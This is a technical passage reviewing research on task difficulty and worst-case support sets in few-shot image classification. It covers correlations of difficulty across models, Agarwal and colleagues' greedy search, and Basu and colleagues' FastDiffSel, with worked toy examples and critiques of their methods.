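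A low score could reflect the task itself or a peculiarity of the model. In *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021) investigated this by scoring the same 10,000 random miniImageNet tasks with several models, using query loss to measure difficulty. The models included prototypical networks with Euclidean distance and with cosine similarity. They also included MAML, which learns starting weights as Meta-SGD does, and ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer.

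For 1-shot tasks and a small four-layer network, the rank correlation of task difficulty between any two of the four training methods was above 0.65. (A value of 1 means that both models put the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the orders were unrelated.) The correlations between the small network and a 12-layer one trained with the same method were 0.49 for ANIL, 0.58 for MAML, and 0.57 and 0.72 for the Euclidean and cosine prototypical networks.

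If the task difficulties for two models follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, correlations of 0.49 to 0.72 mean that a third to a half of one model's hardest 10% of tasks are also in the other's hardest 10%. This is far more than the tenth expected by chance, but it leaves many hard tasks specific to one model. Arnold and colleagues' conclusion that a task that is hard for one model is very likely to be hard for another is therefore too strong for the hardest tasks.

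Basu, Sharaf and colleagues (2021), in *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning*, repeated the comparison on three datasets and found that the overlap depends on the models and data. Agreement was highest between two similar methods, MetaOptNet and R2D2, using the same type of network. It was lowest when both the method and the network differed. On tieredImageNet, three of the seven pairs had correlations above 0.90, but agreement was weaker on miniImageNet. The pattern also appears with later models. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the task accuracies of two methods built on pre-trained networks, using images of road signs.

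The same two groups disagree about the shape of the distribution. Arnold and colleagues describe difficulty as approximately Gaussian. They repeatedly drew 50 of the 10,000 losses and applied a standard test, which rejected the Gaussian 14% of the time on miniImageNet and 17% on tieredImageNet, compared with the 5% expected for Gaussian data. Basu, Sharaf and colleagues instead found that a gamma distribution roughly fits the miniImageNet losses. A gamma distribution has a longer tail on the high side, which here means more very hard tasks. Samples of 50 are a weak test of that tail because most contain none of the hardest 1% of tasks, so the Gaussian may describe typical tasks well but the worst ones poorly.

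### Hard tasks during training

Basu, Sharaf and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between a model's accuracy on the easiest and hardest tasks across CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. A gap this large can arise without a separate group of unusually hard tasks. If 1,000 task accuracies follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected distance from lowest to highest is about 6.5 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of just under eight points is enough to produce the gap.

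Some of the hard tasks contained mismatches like those that researchers have built by hand. In one task, the misclassified queries for "electric guitar" also showed other things, such as people. Other hard tasks contained similar classes, such as malamutes and Dalmatians. These examples don't show how common each cause is.

The main finding of Basu, Sharaf and colleagues is that models forget hard tasks more than easy ones, meaning that they lose more of the accuracy they had reached earlier in training. The team tracked the 15 hardest and 15 easiest tasks from each dataset. By the end of training, accuracy on the hard tasks had fallen from its peak by about 15 points on miniImageNet, 10 on tieredImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-FS. Accuracy on the easy tasks stayed much closer to its peak. Hard tasks also had more sudden drops from one round of training to the next, especially in the last 20 of the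 60 rounds.

Part of the gap between peak and final accuracy on the hard tasks probably comes from how Arnold and colleagues chose them. They define difficulty by the loss of the fully trained model, so a task whose accuracy fluctuates is more likely to count as hard if training happens to stop at a low point. Its final accuracy is then below its peak even if the model has forgotten nothing in particular. Choosing the hard tasks with a separately trained model would reduce this effect. But the 50 hardest of 1,000 tasks had a higher average loss than the 50 easiest throughout training, so their difficulty is not just a result of late forgetting.

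Basu, Sharaf and colleagues also tried training on hard tasks. For each batch of eight tasks they drew 32 more, and updated the model only on the eight with the highest loss. Accuracy on each model's 30 hardest test tasks rose in 21 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and number of shots, fell in six and stayed the same in three. The largest gain was five points, from 30.6% to 35.6% for one model on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, but a prototypical network's accuracy on the same dataset dropped from 36.0% to 33.7%. Starting with easy tasks and moving to hard ones generally did worse than ordinary training.

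Training on hard tasks looks less useful if the goal is high average performance. Arnold and colleagues compared five ways of weighting training tasks in 24 settings. Weighting only harder-than-average tasks was among the best approaches in four settings, compared with ten for ordinary random sampling and 19 for spreading the weight evenly over all difficulty levels.

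## Greedy search for the most harmful labelled examples

Random sampling is slow to find the worst support sets because each draw is made without using the results of earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues instead wrote a search that changes one support example at a time and keeps whichever change lowers accuracy most. With one image per class, the search found support sets of unaltered benchmark images that lowered accuracy to about 5% on a typical five-class task, where guessing would give 20%.

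### How the search works

The search needs a trained model, a pool of candidates for each class and a fixed query set. It proceeds as follows:

1. Pick the support examples at random.
2. Take one support example and try every other candidate from its class in its place. Each time, adapt the model to the new support set and measure its accuracy on the whole query set.
3. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest accuracy.
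4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other support examples, which completes one sweep.
5. Start another sweep from the support set found so far, and stop after three sweeps.

The search is called greedy because it always takes the largest immediate drop in accuracy and never accepts a temporary rise. If it keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy instead, it searches for the most helpful support set.

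Agarwal and colleagues illustrate one sweep on the snail and telephone task described earlier. They began with a random image of each class and tried all 400 candidate snails. The first snail in the pool gave 73.5% accuracy and the most harmful one gave 53.8%. They kept that snail and tried all the red peppers, the worst of which lowered accuracy to 37%. After they did the same for the bed, the plain and the telephone, accuracy was 2.9%, or 29 correct answers on 1,000 queries. The sweep tried about 2,000 of some 10¹³ possible support sets.

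If the support images carried no information, accuracy would be near 20%. An accuracy of 2.9% means that the images mislead the model, because almost every query lies on the wrong side of some boundary. The failing set in the nine-set example misleads the model in the same way.

The number of different support sets that a search scores shows when it stopped finding improvements. In a 1-shot search, the first step scores 400 new sets and each later step scores up to 399, since one of the 400 is the current set. Once the search has gone through every class without replacing an image, the remaining steps only repeat old sets. On one CIFAR-FS task, the search scored 3,991 different sets, which is 400 + 9 × 399. Ten of the 15 steps therefore scored new sets, and the last replacement came at the start of the second sweep. On a miniImageNet task with another method, the search scored 5,986 different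 sets, or 400 + 14 × 399, so it was still replacing images in the third sweep.

To check whether three sweeps were enough, Agarwal and colleagues ran ten sweeps on 10-shot tasks, using three methods and two datasets. Accuracy fell steeply at first and changed little after the third sweep. This test used only five tasks for each combination of method and dataset. It also can't show whether a different random start would have led to a worse support set.

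### The search on the nine-set example

The nine-set example shows how the starting point can matter. The only failing pair is A at 1.75 with B at 0.75, and the other eight sets all give 100%. Suppose that the search replaces the A example first and then the B example, and keeps the current one when there is a tie:

| Starting set | After replacing A | After replacing B | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
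| B at 0.75, any A (3 starts) | A is at 1.75 | No change | 0% |
| A at 1.75, B at 2.5 or 2.25 (2 starts) | No change | B is at 0.75 | 0% |
| A at 0 or 0.25, B at 2.5 or 2.25 (4 starts) | No change | No change | 100% |

The search finds the failing pair from five of the nine starts. More sweeps don't help with the other four, because replacing any one example still gives 100%. Three independent random starts raise the chance of finding the pair to 1 − (4/9)³, or about 91%. Agarwal and colleagues' pseudocode draws a new random start for each sweep, but in their text each sweep continues from the last.

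Another remedy is to maximise query loss instead of minimising accuracy. From A at 0 and B at 2.5, moving A to 1.75 leaves accuracy at 100% but raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.331. Moving B to 0.75 then raises the loss to 2.127. Using the loss, the search reaches the failing pair in a single sweep from all nine starting points. Basu and colleagues describe the greedy search as maximising loss, although Agarwal and colleagues defined it with accuracy.

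Real tasks are less prone to ties. With 1,000 queries, accuracy moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and most replacements probably change a few predictions. But a greedy search on a real task can still miss two images that do harm only together. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it finds a local optimum, meaning a set that no single replacement makes worse. The worst-case accuracies they report are therefore upper limits on the true worst case.

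### Results for six methods

Agarwal and colleagues searched for harmful support sets for six meta-learning methods. Two, MAML and Meta-Curvature, adapt the whole network with a few gradient steps. Three others keep the embeddings fixed and fit a linear classifier to the support set. R2D2 and MetaOptNet-Ridge fit it by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. MetaOptNet-SVM uses a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The sixth method is prototypical networks.

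The datasets were CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet and FC100, which splits the same 100 classes as CIFAR-FS so that the test classes are less similar to the training classes. As in the snail task, each class had 400 candidates and 200 queries. For each method and dataset, the team searched 500 random tasks in the 1-shot setting and 100 in the 5-shot and 10-shot settings. They estimated average accuracy separately, from 1,000 random tasks.

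Each worst-case figure is the lowest accuracy found on a task, averaged over all the tasks searched. It therefore describes a typical choice of classes, whereas Fu and colleagues' ACC_1 is the score of the single worst task in a sample. The results for MetaOptNet-SVM were as follows:

| Dataset | Shots | Worst (%) | Average (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.27 | 70.79 | 87.65 |
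| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 14.92 | 83.98 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-FS | 10 | 22.24 | 87.11 | 93.56 |
| FC100 | 1 | 5.29 | 38.19 | 60.14 |
| FC100 | 5 | 5.75 | 54.45 | 74.01 |
| FC100 | 10 | 9.54 | 60.52 | 77.03 |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 4.82 | 59.03 | 80.38 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 9.52 | 75.54 | 85.41 |
| miniImageNet | 10 | 15.93 | 80.16 | 90.63 |

Across all 18 combinations of method and dataset, 1-shot worst-case accuracy was between 4.5% and 7.3%, while average accuracy ranged from 32% to 71%. A method that is twice as accurate on average is no safer against the worst support set. Adapting the whole network was no better or worse than fitting only the last layer.

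Going from one shot to ten raised the worst-case accuracy for every method and dataset, but usually raised the average more. For MetaOptNet-SVM, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy widened from 54 to 64 points on miniImageNet but stayed at about 65 on CIFAR-FS. Ten random images per class are unlikely to all be bad, so chance matters less as the support set grows, but a search can still look for ten bad ones. In 12 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, the worst 10-shot accuracy was below the 20% expected from guessing.

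The benefit of good examples, by contrast, shrinks as shots increase. On miniImageNet, the best support set was 21 points above average with one shot and 10 points above with ten. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical image segmentation, where a model outlines structures in a scan after seeing a few labelled scans. Choosing examples that resembled the query helped most when there were few examples, and the advantage over random choice largely disappeared with 16.

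The best single image per class gave about the same accuracy as ten random ones. On miniImageNet, MetaOptNet-SVM scored 80.38% with the best 1-shot support sets and averaged 80.16% with random 10-shot sets. The two figures also differed by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-FS and FC100. However, a user couldn't pick images this way, because the search needs the query labels.

As with random sampling, some of the low scores could be due to bad luck with the query images, but the effect is probably small. An accuracy of 5% measured on 1,000 queries has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even the largest error among several thousand support sets should be only a few points.

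The main practical limit is time. One sweep with MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS took about 3 minutes for a 1-shot task, 18 minutes for a 5-shot task and 43 minutes for a 10-shot task on one graphics processor, so three sweeps of a 10-shot task took more than two hours. Basu and colleagues later ran the greedy search with a vision transformer on the much larger image collections of Meta-Dataset. The search again found support sets with low accuracy, but it took 20 to 200 minutes per 5-shot task, at least 20 times as long as their own gradient method.

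### Whether the harmful images are artefacts

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the images the search found are realistic and could cause failures in practice, and they offer four pieces of evidence that differ in strength. If the search had found only mislabelled or unrecognisable images, the remedy would be to clean the data.

The most direct evidence is the correctly labelled, ordinary-looking images mentioned earlier. In the CIFAR-FS examples, Agarwal and colleagues consider only two of the harmful images potentially problematic: a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey-scale picture labelled "plain". In the examples from the other datasets, they single out a grey-scale "girl" and a "nematode" the size of a truck. These examples show that ordinary images can do great harm in a 1-shot task, but they cover only a handful of tasks, and the team doesn't report how many of the selected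 images were mislabelled or odd.

Support images that look poor may also be useful. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) describes a system trained to choose helpful support images. The system outperformed the alternatives at every support set size, and in one example it included a distorted image that no other method had chosen. This makes it hard to follow Agarwal and colleagues' advice that practitioners carefully check their support images, and the team acknowledges that people may not recognise the harmful ones.

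The argument from the 10-shot setting is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues reason that ten examples per class should dilute the effect of any outlier, yet the search finds ten for each class that together sharply reduce accuracy. This would rule out artefacts only if a pool contained fewer than ten artefacts per class. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained models to flag suspicious labels and asked five crowd workers to check each one. They found label errors in 5.85% of the test images of CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS and FC100, and in 5.83% of ImageNet's validation images.

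At a rate of 5.85%, a pool of 400 images would contain about 23 label errors, more than enough to fill ten places. Some of these are borderline, because Northcutt and colleagues counted an error whenever fewer than three of the five workers accepted the given label. Counting only images for which a majority of workers chose the same alternative label lowers the rate to 3.2%, or about 13 per pool. The errors are probably also spread unevenly across classes, so some pools would contain fewer than ten and others many more.

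Label errors alone probably don't explain accuracy below 20%. A model scores that low only when the support images resemble other classes in the task, but a mislabelled CIFAR-100 image may belong to any of 99 other classes, only four of which are in the task. Liang and colleagues' experiments with deliberately wrong labels also showed that images from outside the task do less damage than images from its other classes. A better test would be to repeat the search after removing every image with a doubtful label.

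On one CIFAR-FS task, several different candidates for each of the first two classes gave very low accuracy, so the result didn't depend on a single unusual image per class. After the search had chosen the worst images for those two classes, accuracy was below 50% whichever of the 400 candidates represented the third class. Two harmful images were therefore enough to make accuracy low, even if the other three were ordinary.

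Agarwal and colleagues also point out that 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets scored in one search gave less than 50%. This confirms that the final support set is not an isolated accident, but it is not an estimate of how often a random support set fails, because most of those sets contain harmful images that the search had already chosen. Only the first 799 sets come from the steps for the first two classes. If all the later sets scored below 50%, they account for 3,192 of the 3,335, leaving 143 from the first two steps.

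Whether a support example is harmful can depend on the model as well as on the image. *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) compared rules for choosing support examples and found that a rule could help one model and hurt another. Ordinary few-shot fine-tuning was less sensitive to the choice than other approaches. Agarwal and colleagues searched separately for each method and tested each support set only on the method used to select it, so their results don't show whether a support set that ruins one method would ruin the others.

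### The explanation from class margins

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to the gaps between classes in embedding space. On one CIFAR-FS test task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class scored 94.3%, so the classes were easy to separate with enough data. With the worst choice of one image per class, accuracy was 2.9%. Many boundaries can separate two images, but most of them may separate the rest of the two classes badly. If the classes were compact and far apart, any image would lie near the centre of its class, and the choice of image would hardly matter.

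They support this idea with a theorem about two classes. The embeddings have d dimensions and follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The model receives one random example from each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two. The theorem sets the length of μ to rσ, where

r = d + √(2dt) + 2t.

Then, with probability at least (1 − e⁻ᵗ)², the classifier's error rate is at most Φ(−r), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −r. Here t can be any positive number. A larger t makes the bound more likely to hold but requires the classes to be further apart.

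The proof uses a ball of radius rσ around each class centre. If each support example falls inside the ball of its own class, and the balls are far enough apart, the boundary passes outside both balls. The classifier can then go wrong only on queries beyond the boundary, which are extremely rare because they must lie outside the ball of their class.

Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that this requires a large separation, because r grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 2,560 dimensions and t = 3, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%, but it requires each centre to be about 2,690σ from the midpoint.

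A correction to the proof makes the required distance much smaller. The squared distance between an example and its class centre, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The chance of falling inside the ball therefore depends on r², but the proof applies the bound to r. Using the standard bound correctly gives

r² = d + 2√(dt) + 2t,

so r is about 52 in the same example. The proof also needs the length of μ to exceed 2rσ, not rσ as in the theorem. With both corrections, about 105σ is enough, and the requirement grows with the square root of d.

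The theorem covers random support examples, but the search picks the worst of 400 per class. The corrected version extends to that case. With t = 10, all 800 candidates fall inside their balls with a probability of at least 96%, and the required distance is only about 108σ. No choice of support images could then cause a failure.

Such a separation is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem gives no information about classes that are closer together, although Agarwal and colleagues take it to suggest that models will be sensitive unless the classes are well separated. The same Gaussian model provides a counterexample. Let m be the distance from a centre to the midpoint, measured in units of σ, and consider half the difference between a query's squared distances to the wrong and the right support example, in units of σ². The model classifies the query correctly when this quantity is positive.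 Over random support examples and queries, it has

mean = 2m² and variance = 8m² + 3d.

For m = 15 and d = 2,560, the mean is 450 and the standard deviation is about 97. An error requires a value more than 4.6 standard deviations below the mean. The model therefore classifies over 99.99% of queries correctly at a small fraction of the distance in the theorem.

Real embeddings also may not vary equally in every direction. If images of a class differ mainly along a few directions, some will lie much closer to another class than the Gaussian model predicts. So although the theorem shows that wide margins would prevent these failures, it can't establish that narrow margins caused the ones the search found.

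### Training on the worst support sets

Agarwal and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with adversarial training, which exposes a model during training to the inputs that hurt it most. Starting from models trained in the usual way, they trained for another 60 rounds of 1,000 tasks and ran three sweeps of the greedy search to find harmful examples for the training tasks. The search then looked for the worst support sets again, both for tasks made of training classes and for tasks made of new classes:

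| Dataset | Method | Training tasks, before (%) | Training tasks, after (%) | Test tasks, before (%) | Test tasks, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 13.83 | 46.34 | 6.14 | 6.76 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 77.75 | 90.08 | 5.17 | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-SVM | 9.74 | 93.47 | 5.27 | 4.97 |
| FC100 | R2D2 | 8.95 | 45.01 | 6.13 | 6.44 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 14.27 | 79.67 | 5.44 | 5.47 |
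| FC100 | MetaOptNet-SVM | 18.05 | 90.37 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, the search could no longer find a seriously damaging support set for most training tasks, but it succeeded as easily as before on test tasks. All six test results changed by less than one point. The training also lowered the average test accuracy of the two MetaOptNet versions on FC100 by about 2.3 points.

MetaOptNet-Ridge shows the same gap on CIFAR-FS even without adversarial training, with a worst-case accuracy of 77.75% on training tasks but only 5.17% on test tasks. The network learns to group examples of each training class tightly and keep the classes apart, but this doesn't carry over to new classes. Since few-shot models are meant to handle new classes, robustness on the training classes is of little practical use.

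Agarwal and colleagues describe their adversarial training procedure in two ways. In the main text, the model adapts to the harmful images during training, which teaches it to cope with a bad support set. In the appendix, the harmful images serve as query data for updating the model, which teaches it to classify those images. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to try both versions before concluding that adversarial training can't work.

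On the training tasks, adversarial training produced compact, widely separated classes, and the models became robust. On the test tasks, the classes didn't become compact enough, and the models stayed fragile. Both outcomes fit the team's explanation from margins, so *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) goes too far when it treats the failed training as evidence against that explanation and considers the real cause of the sensitivity unknown. Why the wider margins don't transfer to new classes remains unexplained.

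Agarwal and colleagues also contrast their result with *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, which found that keeping the support sets fixed during training did no harm and almost always improved performance. They conclude that the choice of support data during training matters. Their experiment clearly supports this for worst-case accuracy on training classes. On new classes, however, choosing the training support sets by greedy search made almost no difference to worst-case accuracy.

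## FastDiffSel: selecting hard examples with one gradient step

Greedy search adapts the model again for every replacement it tries, so it takes longer with a larger pool or more shots. Basu and colleagues developed FastDiffSel for large image collections. It adapts the model once, to the whole search pool, and uses a gradient to estimate how much harm each image does. It then selects the most harmful images of each class as the support set.

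### The objective

FastDiffSel needs a trained network f, a query set and a search pool. The pool contains every image of the task's classes that is not in the query set. Each pool image i has a selection weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the image belongs to the support set and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to find the weights that

maximise L(w) = Σ loss(x, y, w), summed over the queries x and their true classes y,

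subject to two constraints:

- each wᵢ is 0 or 1;
- at most kⱼ of the weights in class j are 1.

Here loss(x, y, w) is the loss on a query after the model adapts to the chosen images, and kⱼ is the number of shots in class j. The same support set maximises both L, which adds up the losses, and the query loss defined earlier, which averages them.

A pool of 50,000 images divided evenly among five classes allows about 4 × 10⁸⁹ different 5-shot support sets, so checking every combination is even less practical here than in the snail and telephone task. Each weight can only be 0 or 1, so the loss has no slope to indicate which images are worth trying.

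FastDiffSel creates a slope by letting the weights take any value. It adapts by computing prototypes, each of which is now a weighted mean over the class's images in the pool:

cⱼ = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

If kⱼ weights are 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted prototype is the ordinary prototype of the chosen images. If all the weights are equal, it is the mean of the whole class. Between these cases, a small change in one weight slightly changes the prototype and the loss.

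### The harmful direction

The gradient for a single weight follows from two rules of calculus. Let W be the sum of the weights in class j. By the quotient rule,

∂cⱼ/∂wᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − cⱼ) / W,

so raising an image's weight moves the prototype towards that image. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss is

∂L/∂wᵢ = gⱼ · (f(xᵢ) − cⱼ) / W,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prototype. It points in the direction in which moving the prototype raises the loss fastest. Differentiating the loss of a prototypical network gives

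gⱼ = Σ 2 · (1[y = j] − p(j | x)) · (cⱼ − f(x)), summed over the queries,

where 1[y = j] is 1 for queries of class j and 0 for all others.

The gradient step moves the prototype of class j away from each query of that class, in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong classes. It moves the prototype towards each query of another class, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gives to class j. Queries that the model classifies correctly with near certainty have almost no influence.

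All images of a class share the same gⱼ, cⱼ and W, so if W is positive, the order of their gradients depends only on gⱼ · f(xᵢ), which measures how far each image lies along the harmful direction. Images that pull the prototype furthest in that direction rank first.

This is also why FastDiffSel doesn't need to compare combinations of images. The prototype of a support set is the mean of its images, so choosing the kⱼ highest-scoring images moves it as far as possible in the harmful direction.

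The direction itself is an approximation, because FastDiffSel measures gⱼ while the prototypes are still near the centres of their classes and treats each class as if the other prototypes will stay there. Once all the prototypes have moved, a different direction may be more harmful.

Scoring images one at a time can also select near-duplicates. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* reports that a rival method that scored medical images separately chose several that looked alike. Near-duplicates waste places in a support set meant to help the model. In a harmful support set, the objective doesn't discourage them, because five near-copies of the worst image do about as much damage as that image alone would in a 1-shot task. A 5-shot task may then contain little more information than a 1-shot task. The risk is probably greatest for collections like ORBIT, whose images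 are video frames.

### From weights to a support set

FastDiffSel starts with random weights and takes one large step uphill:

ŵᵢ = wᵢ + 200 · ∂L/∂wᵢ.

The new weights can be large or negative, so they no longer represent a choice of kⱼ images. The next step is a projection, which replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy a constraint. Basu and colleagues don't use the original limit on the number of non-zero weights (the ℓ0 constraint). They limit the sum of the absolute values instead (the ℓ1 constraint), which tends to produce many zeros and is easier to handle mathematically. For each class, the problem is to

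minimise ½ Σ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² subject to Σ |wᵢ| ≤ kⱼ.

The standard solution adds a penalty, λ · (Σ |wᵢ| − kⱼ), which lets each weight be found separately. If wᵢ is positive, the derivative is wᵢ − ŵᵢ + λ, which is zero at wᵢ = ŵᵢ − λ. This is possible only if ŵᵢ is greater than λ. Similarly, if ŵᵢ is less than −λ, the solution is ŵᵢ + λ. In all other cases it is zero. The three cases combine into

wᵢ = sign(ŵᵢ) · max(|ŵᵢ| − λ, 0).

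This operation, soft-thresholding, moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. A root-finding routine searches for the λ at which the absolute values of the resulting weights add up to kⱼ. If the absolute values already add up to less than kⱼ before thresholding, λ is zero. FastDiffSel then sorts the images by weight and selects the kⱼ images with the largest weights.

Basu and colleagues justify the ℓ1 constraint by saying that projecting onto the original constraint is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known. This projection only requires sorting the weights, so it is not NP-hard, though many optimisation problems with a limit on the number of non-zero weights are. The nearest vector with at most kⱼ non-zero weights keeps the kⱼ weights furthest from zero and sets the others to zero. If the weights must also be 0 or 1, the nearest vector gives a 1 to the kⱼ largest weights,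 leaving out any below ½.

For a single step, the projection is unnecessary. Soft-thresholding never reverses the order of two weights, so sorting before the projection selects the same images. Sorting first also avoids the ties that the projection creates, as the nine-set example shows.

### The nine-set example

In that example, class A's candidates are at 0, 0.25 and 1.75, class B's are at 2.5, 2.25 and 0.75, and the queries are at 0.25 (A) and 2.25 (B). If all the weights start at 1 instead of at random values, the initial prototypes are the class means, 0.667 for A and 1.833 for B.

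Each query is 0.417 from its own prototype and 1.583 from the other one. The model therefore classifies both correctly but gives the wrong class a probability of 8.8%. For class A, the gradient at the prototype is

g = 2 × 0.088 × 0.417 + 2 × 0.088 × 1.583 ≈ 0.354.

The first term comes from the A query, which pushes the prototype away, and the second from the B query, which pulls it closer. Both move it to the right.

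The three weights add up to 3, so the step adds 200 × 0.354 / 3 ≈ 23.6 times each candidate's distance to the right of the prototype:

| Candidate for A | Starting weight | After the step | After projection, k = 1 | After projection, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −14.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 26.5 | 1 | 2 |

For k = 1, λ is 25.5, and only the candidate at 1.75 has a non-zero weight. Class B is the mirror image of class A, so the same calculation selects the candidate at 0.75. These two candidates form the failing pair, with 0% accuracy. FastDiffSel finds this pair in one step, whereas a greedy search that minimises accuracy misses it from four of the nine starting points.

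With two shots, λ is 24.5 and again only one weight is positive. The other two candidates tie for second place at zero, and Basu and colleagues don't say how FastDiffSel breaks ties. If it takes the first candidate for each class, it adds A at 0 and B at 2.5, giving a query loss of 0.201. Sorting the weights before the projection would add A at 0.25 and B at 2.25, giving a loss of 0.313, the highest of any 2-shot support set in the example.

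The objective can also favour an outlier over images that cause more mistakes, because loss has no upper limit and one very large error can outweigh two ordinary ones. Suppose that class A has a fourth candidate, at 6. Starting again from weights of 1, FastDiffSel selects it together with the B candidate at 0.75. The average query loss rises to 16.4, compared with 2.1 for the original failing pair, because the A query is extremely far from its prototype. But the model classifies the B query correctly, so accuracy is 50% instead of 0%.

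### The size of the step

Basu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.01 to 500 and chose 200 because it produced the most difficult tasks. If all the weights started equal, the rate wouldn't affect the order of the images. In the nine-set example, even a rate of 1 would give the A candidate at 1.75 the largest weight.

The rate matters because the starting weights are random. Unless the random numbers are fixed in advance, the selection can vary between runs, although Basu and colleagues call it deterministic. An image may rank highly because it is harmful or because it started with a large weight.

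The starting weights matter more in larger pools because the gradient has a factor of 1/W. Basu and colleagues don't say how they draw these weights. If they draw them uniformly between 0 and 1, a class with 10,000 candidates has a W of about 5,000, and a rate of 200 multiplies each image's pull, gⱼ · (f(xᵢ) − cⱼ), by only 0.04. One image's pull must then exceed another's by 25 to offset a difference of 1 in their starting weights. Equal starting weights would remove this problem.

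But a rate of 500 worked less well than 200, which shouldn't happen if a high rate only reduced the influence of chance. The ties could explain this. A larger step spreads the weights further apart, so the projection sets more of them to zero. Once the kⱼ largest weights exceed the smallest of them by a total of kⱼ or more, the projection leaves fewer than kⱼ positive weights, and tie-breaking decides the remaining places. The best rate may therefore be a compromise between the randomness of the starting weights and that of the ties. Using equal starting weights and sorting before the projection would avoid both problems.

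### Why further steps make tasks easier

Repeating FastDiffSel's gradient step made the tasks easier, although gradient methods usually take many small steps. Basu and colleagues measured query accuracy with the extracted support set after each iteration, and it was always lowest after the first. They suggest that the weights are a poor starting point for the next step because the first projection leaves too few of them non-zero.

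The nine-set example shows a more specific way this can happen. After the first step with k = 1, the A weights are 0, 0 and 1, and the prototype is at 1.75. The gradient at the prototype still points right, with a value of 3.52, but the other two candidates lie to the left. A second step at the same rate changes the weights to about −1,233, −1,057 and 1.

The ℓ1 constraint limits absolute values, so the projection keeps an image with a large negative weight just as it would keep one with a large positive weight. In the example, it turns the three weights into −1, 0 and 0. The weighted prototype is then (−1 × 0) / (−1) = 0, which is the position of the most helpful candidate. The same happens in class B, and the query loss falls from 2.127 to 0.007.

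The relaxed problem allows negative weights, unlike the original. Forbidding them would leave the weights at 0, 0 and 1 after the second step, and the prototype would stay at 1.75. It is uncertain whether negative weights also explain the result on real images, and this would be worth testing before concluding that one step is inherently better than several.

### Speed

Basu and colleagues compared FastDiffSel with greedy search on 50 five-way, five-shot tasks from each of the ten collections in Meta-Dataset, using the same query sets for both. The selecting model was a small vision transformer. The two searches found tasks of similar average accuracy in every collection. Both can miss the worst support set, so this agreement doesn't show that either came close to finding it.

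FastDiffSel was at least twenty times faster than greedy search, with the biggest advantage for the largest pools. At 20 to 200 minutes per task, greedy search would need between 33 and 333 days on one graphics processor to produce the 2,400 tasks in the benchmark that Basu and colleagues later built. These figures are underestimates, because many of those tasks have more classes and more shots.

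In theory, the difference is even larger. For N classes, k shots, d candidates per class and r sweeps, greedy search adapts the model about N · k · d · r times. A 5-way 5-shot search with 400 candidates per class and three sweeps takes about 30,000 adaptations. FastDiffSel adapts the model once and computes one gradient, which doesn't have to pass back through the network because the embeddings stay fixed.

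With prototypes, though, greedy search doesn't have to be so slow. Both methods have to embed every image in the pool, but after that, replacing one support image changes only one prototype, so greedy search only needs to recompute the distances from that prototype to the queries. With 10,000 candidates per class, 50 queries and embeddings of 384 numbers (the size that a small vision transformer produces), three sweeps of a 5-way 5-shot search require about 14 billion multiplications. A graphics processor can do these in about a second if it handles the candidates in large batches. Much of the measured speed-up therefore probably comes from how Basu and colleagues implemented greedy search.

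No such shortcut exists when each candidate support set requires fine-tuning a network. In *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection*, the search for helpful support sets of four images required too much computation with pools of more than 32. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), a benchmark for finding and labelling objects in images, raises a similar objection to a method by Madan and colleagues, which fine-tunes an object detector on many candidate support sets and keeps the most helpful. Its alternative, which uses no model, draws several random sets of examples for each class and keeps the one in which the boxes around the objects are largest on average.

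### Why greedy search once looked faster

Agarwal and colleagues had already considered weighting the candidates and limiting how many weights could be non-zero. In a footnote, they report that their greedy search was faster and more efficient than this more sophisticated approach. They don't give a reason, but their experiments differed from those of Basu and colleagues in several ways that could explain the result.

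Each adaptation takes more computation in a weighted search, which has to adapt the model to all 2,000 candidates, than in greedy search, which adapts it to only five images at a time in a 5-way 1-shot task. With prototypes, this only means averaging more embeddings. For MetaOptNet-SVM, the support vector machine has one unknown for each combination of image and class, so the number of unknowns rises from 25 to 10,000. The solving time typically grows with the cube of that number, so one adaptation to the full pool could take longer than thousands of small ones. For MAML and Meta-Curvature, the search would have to run the network on all 2,000 images and differentiate through the fine-tuning steps.

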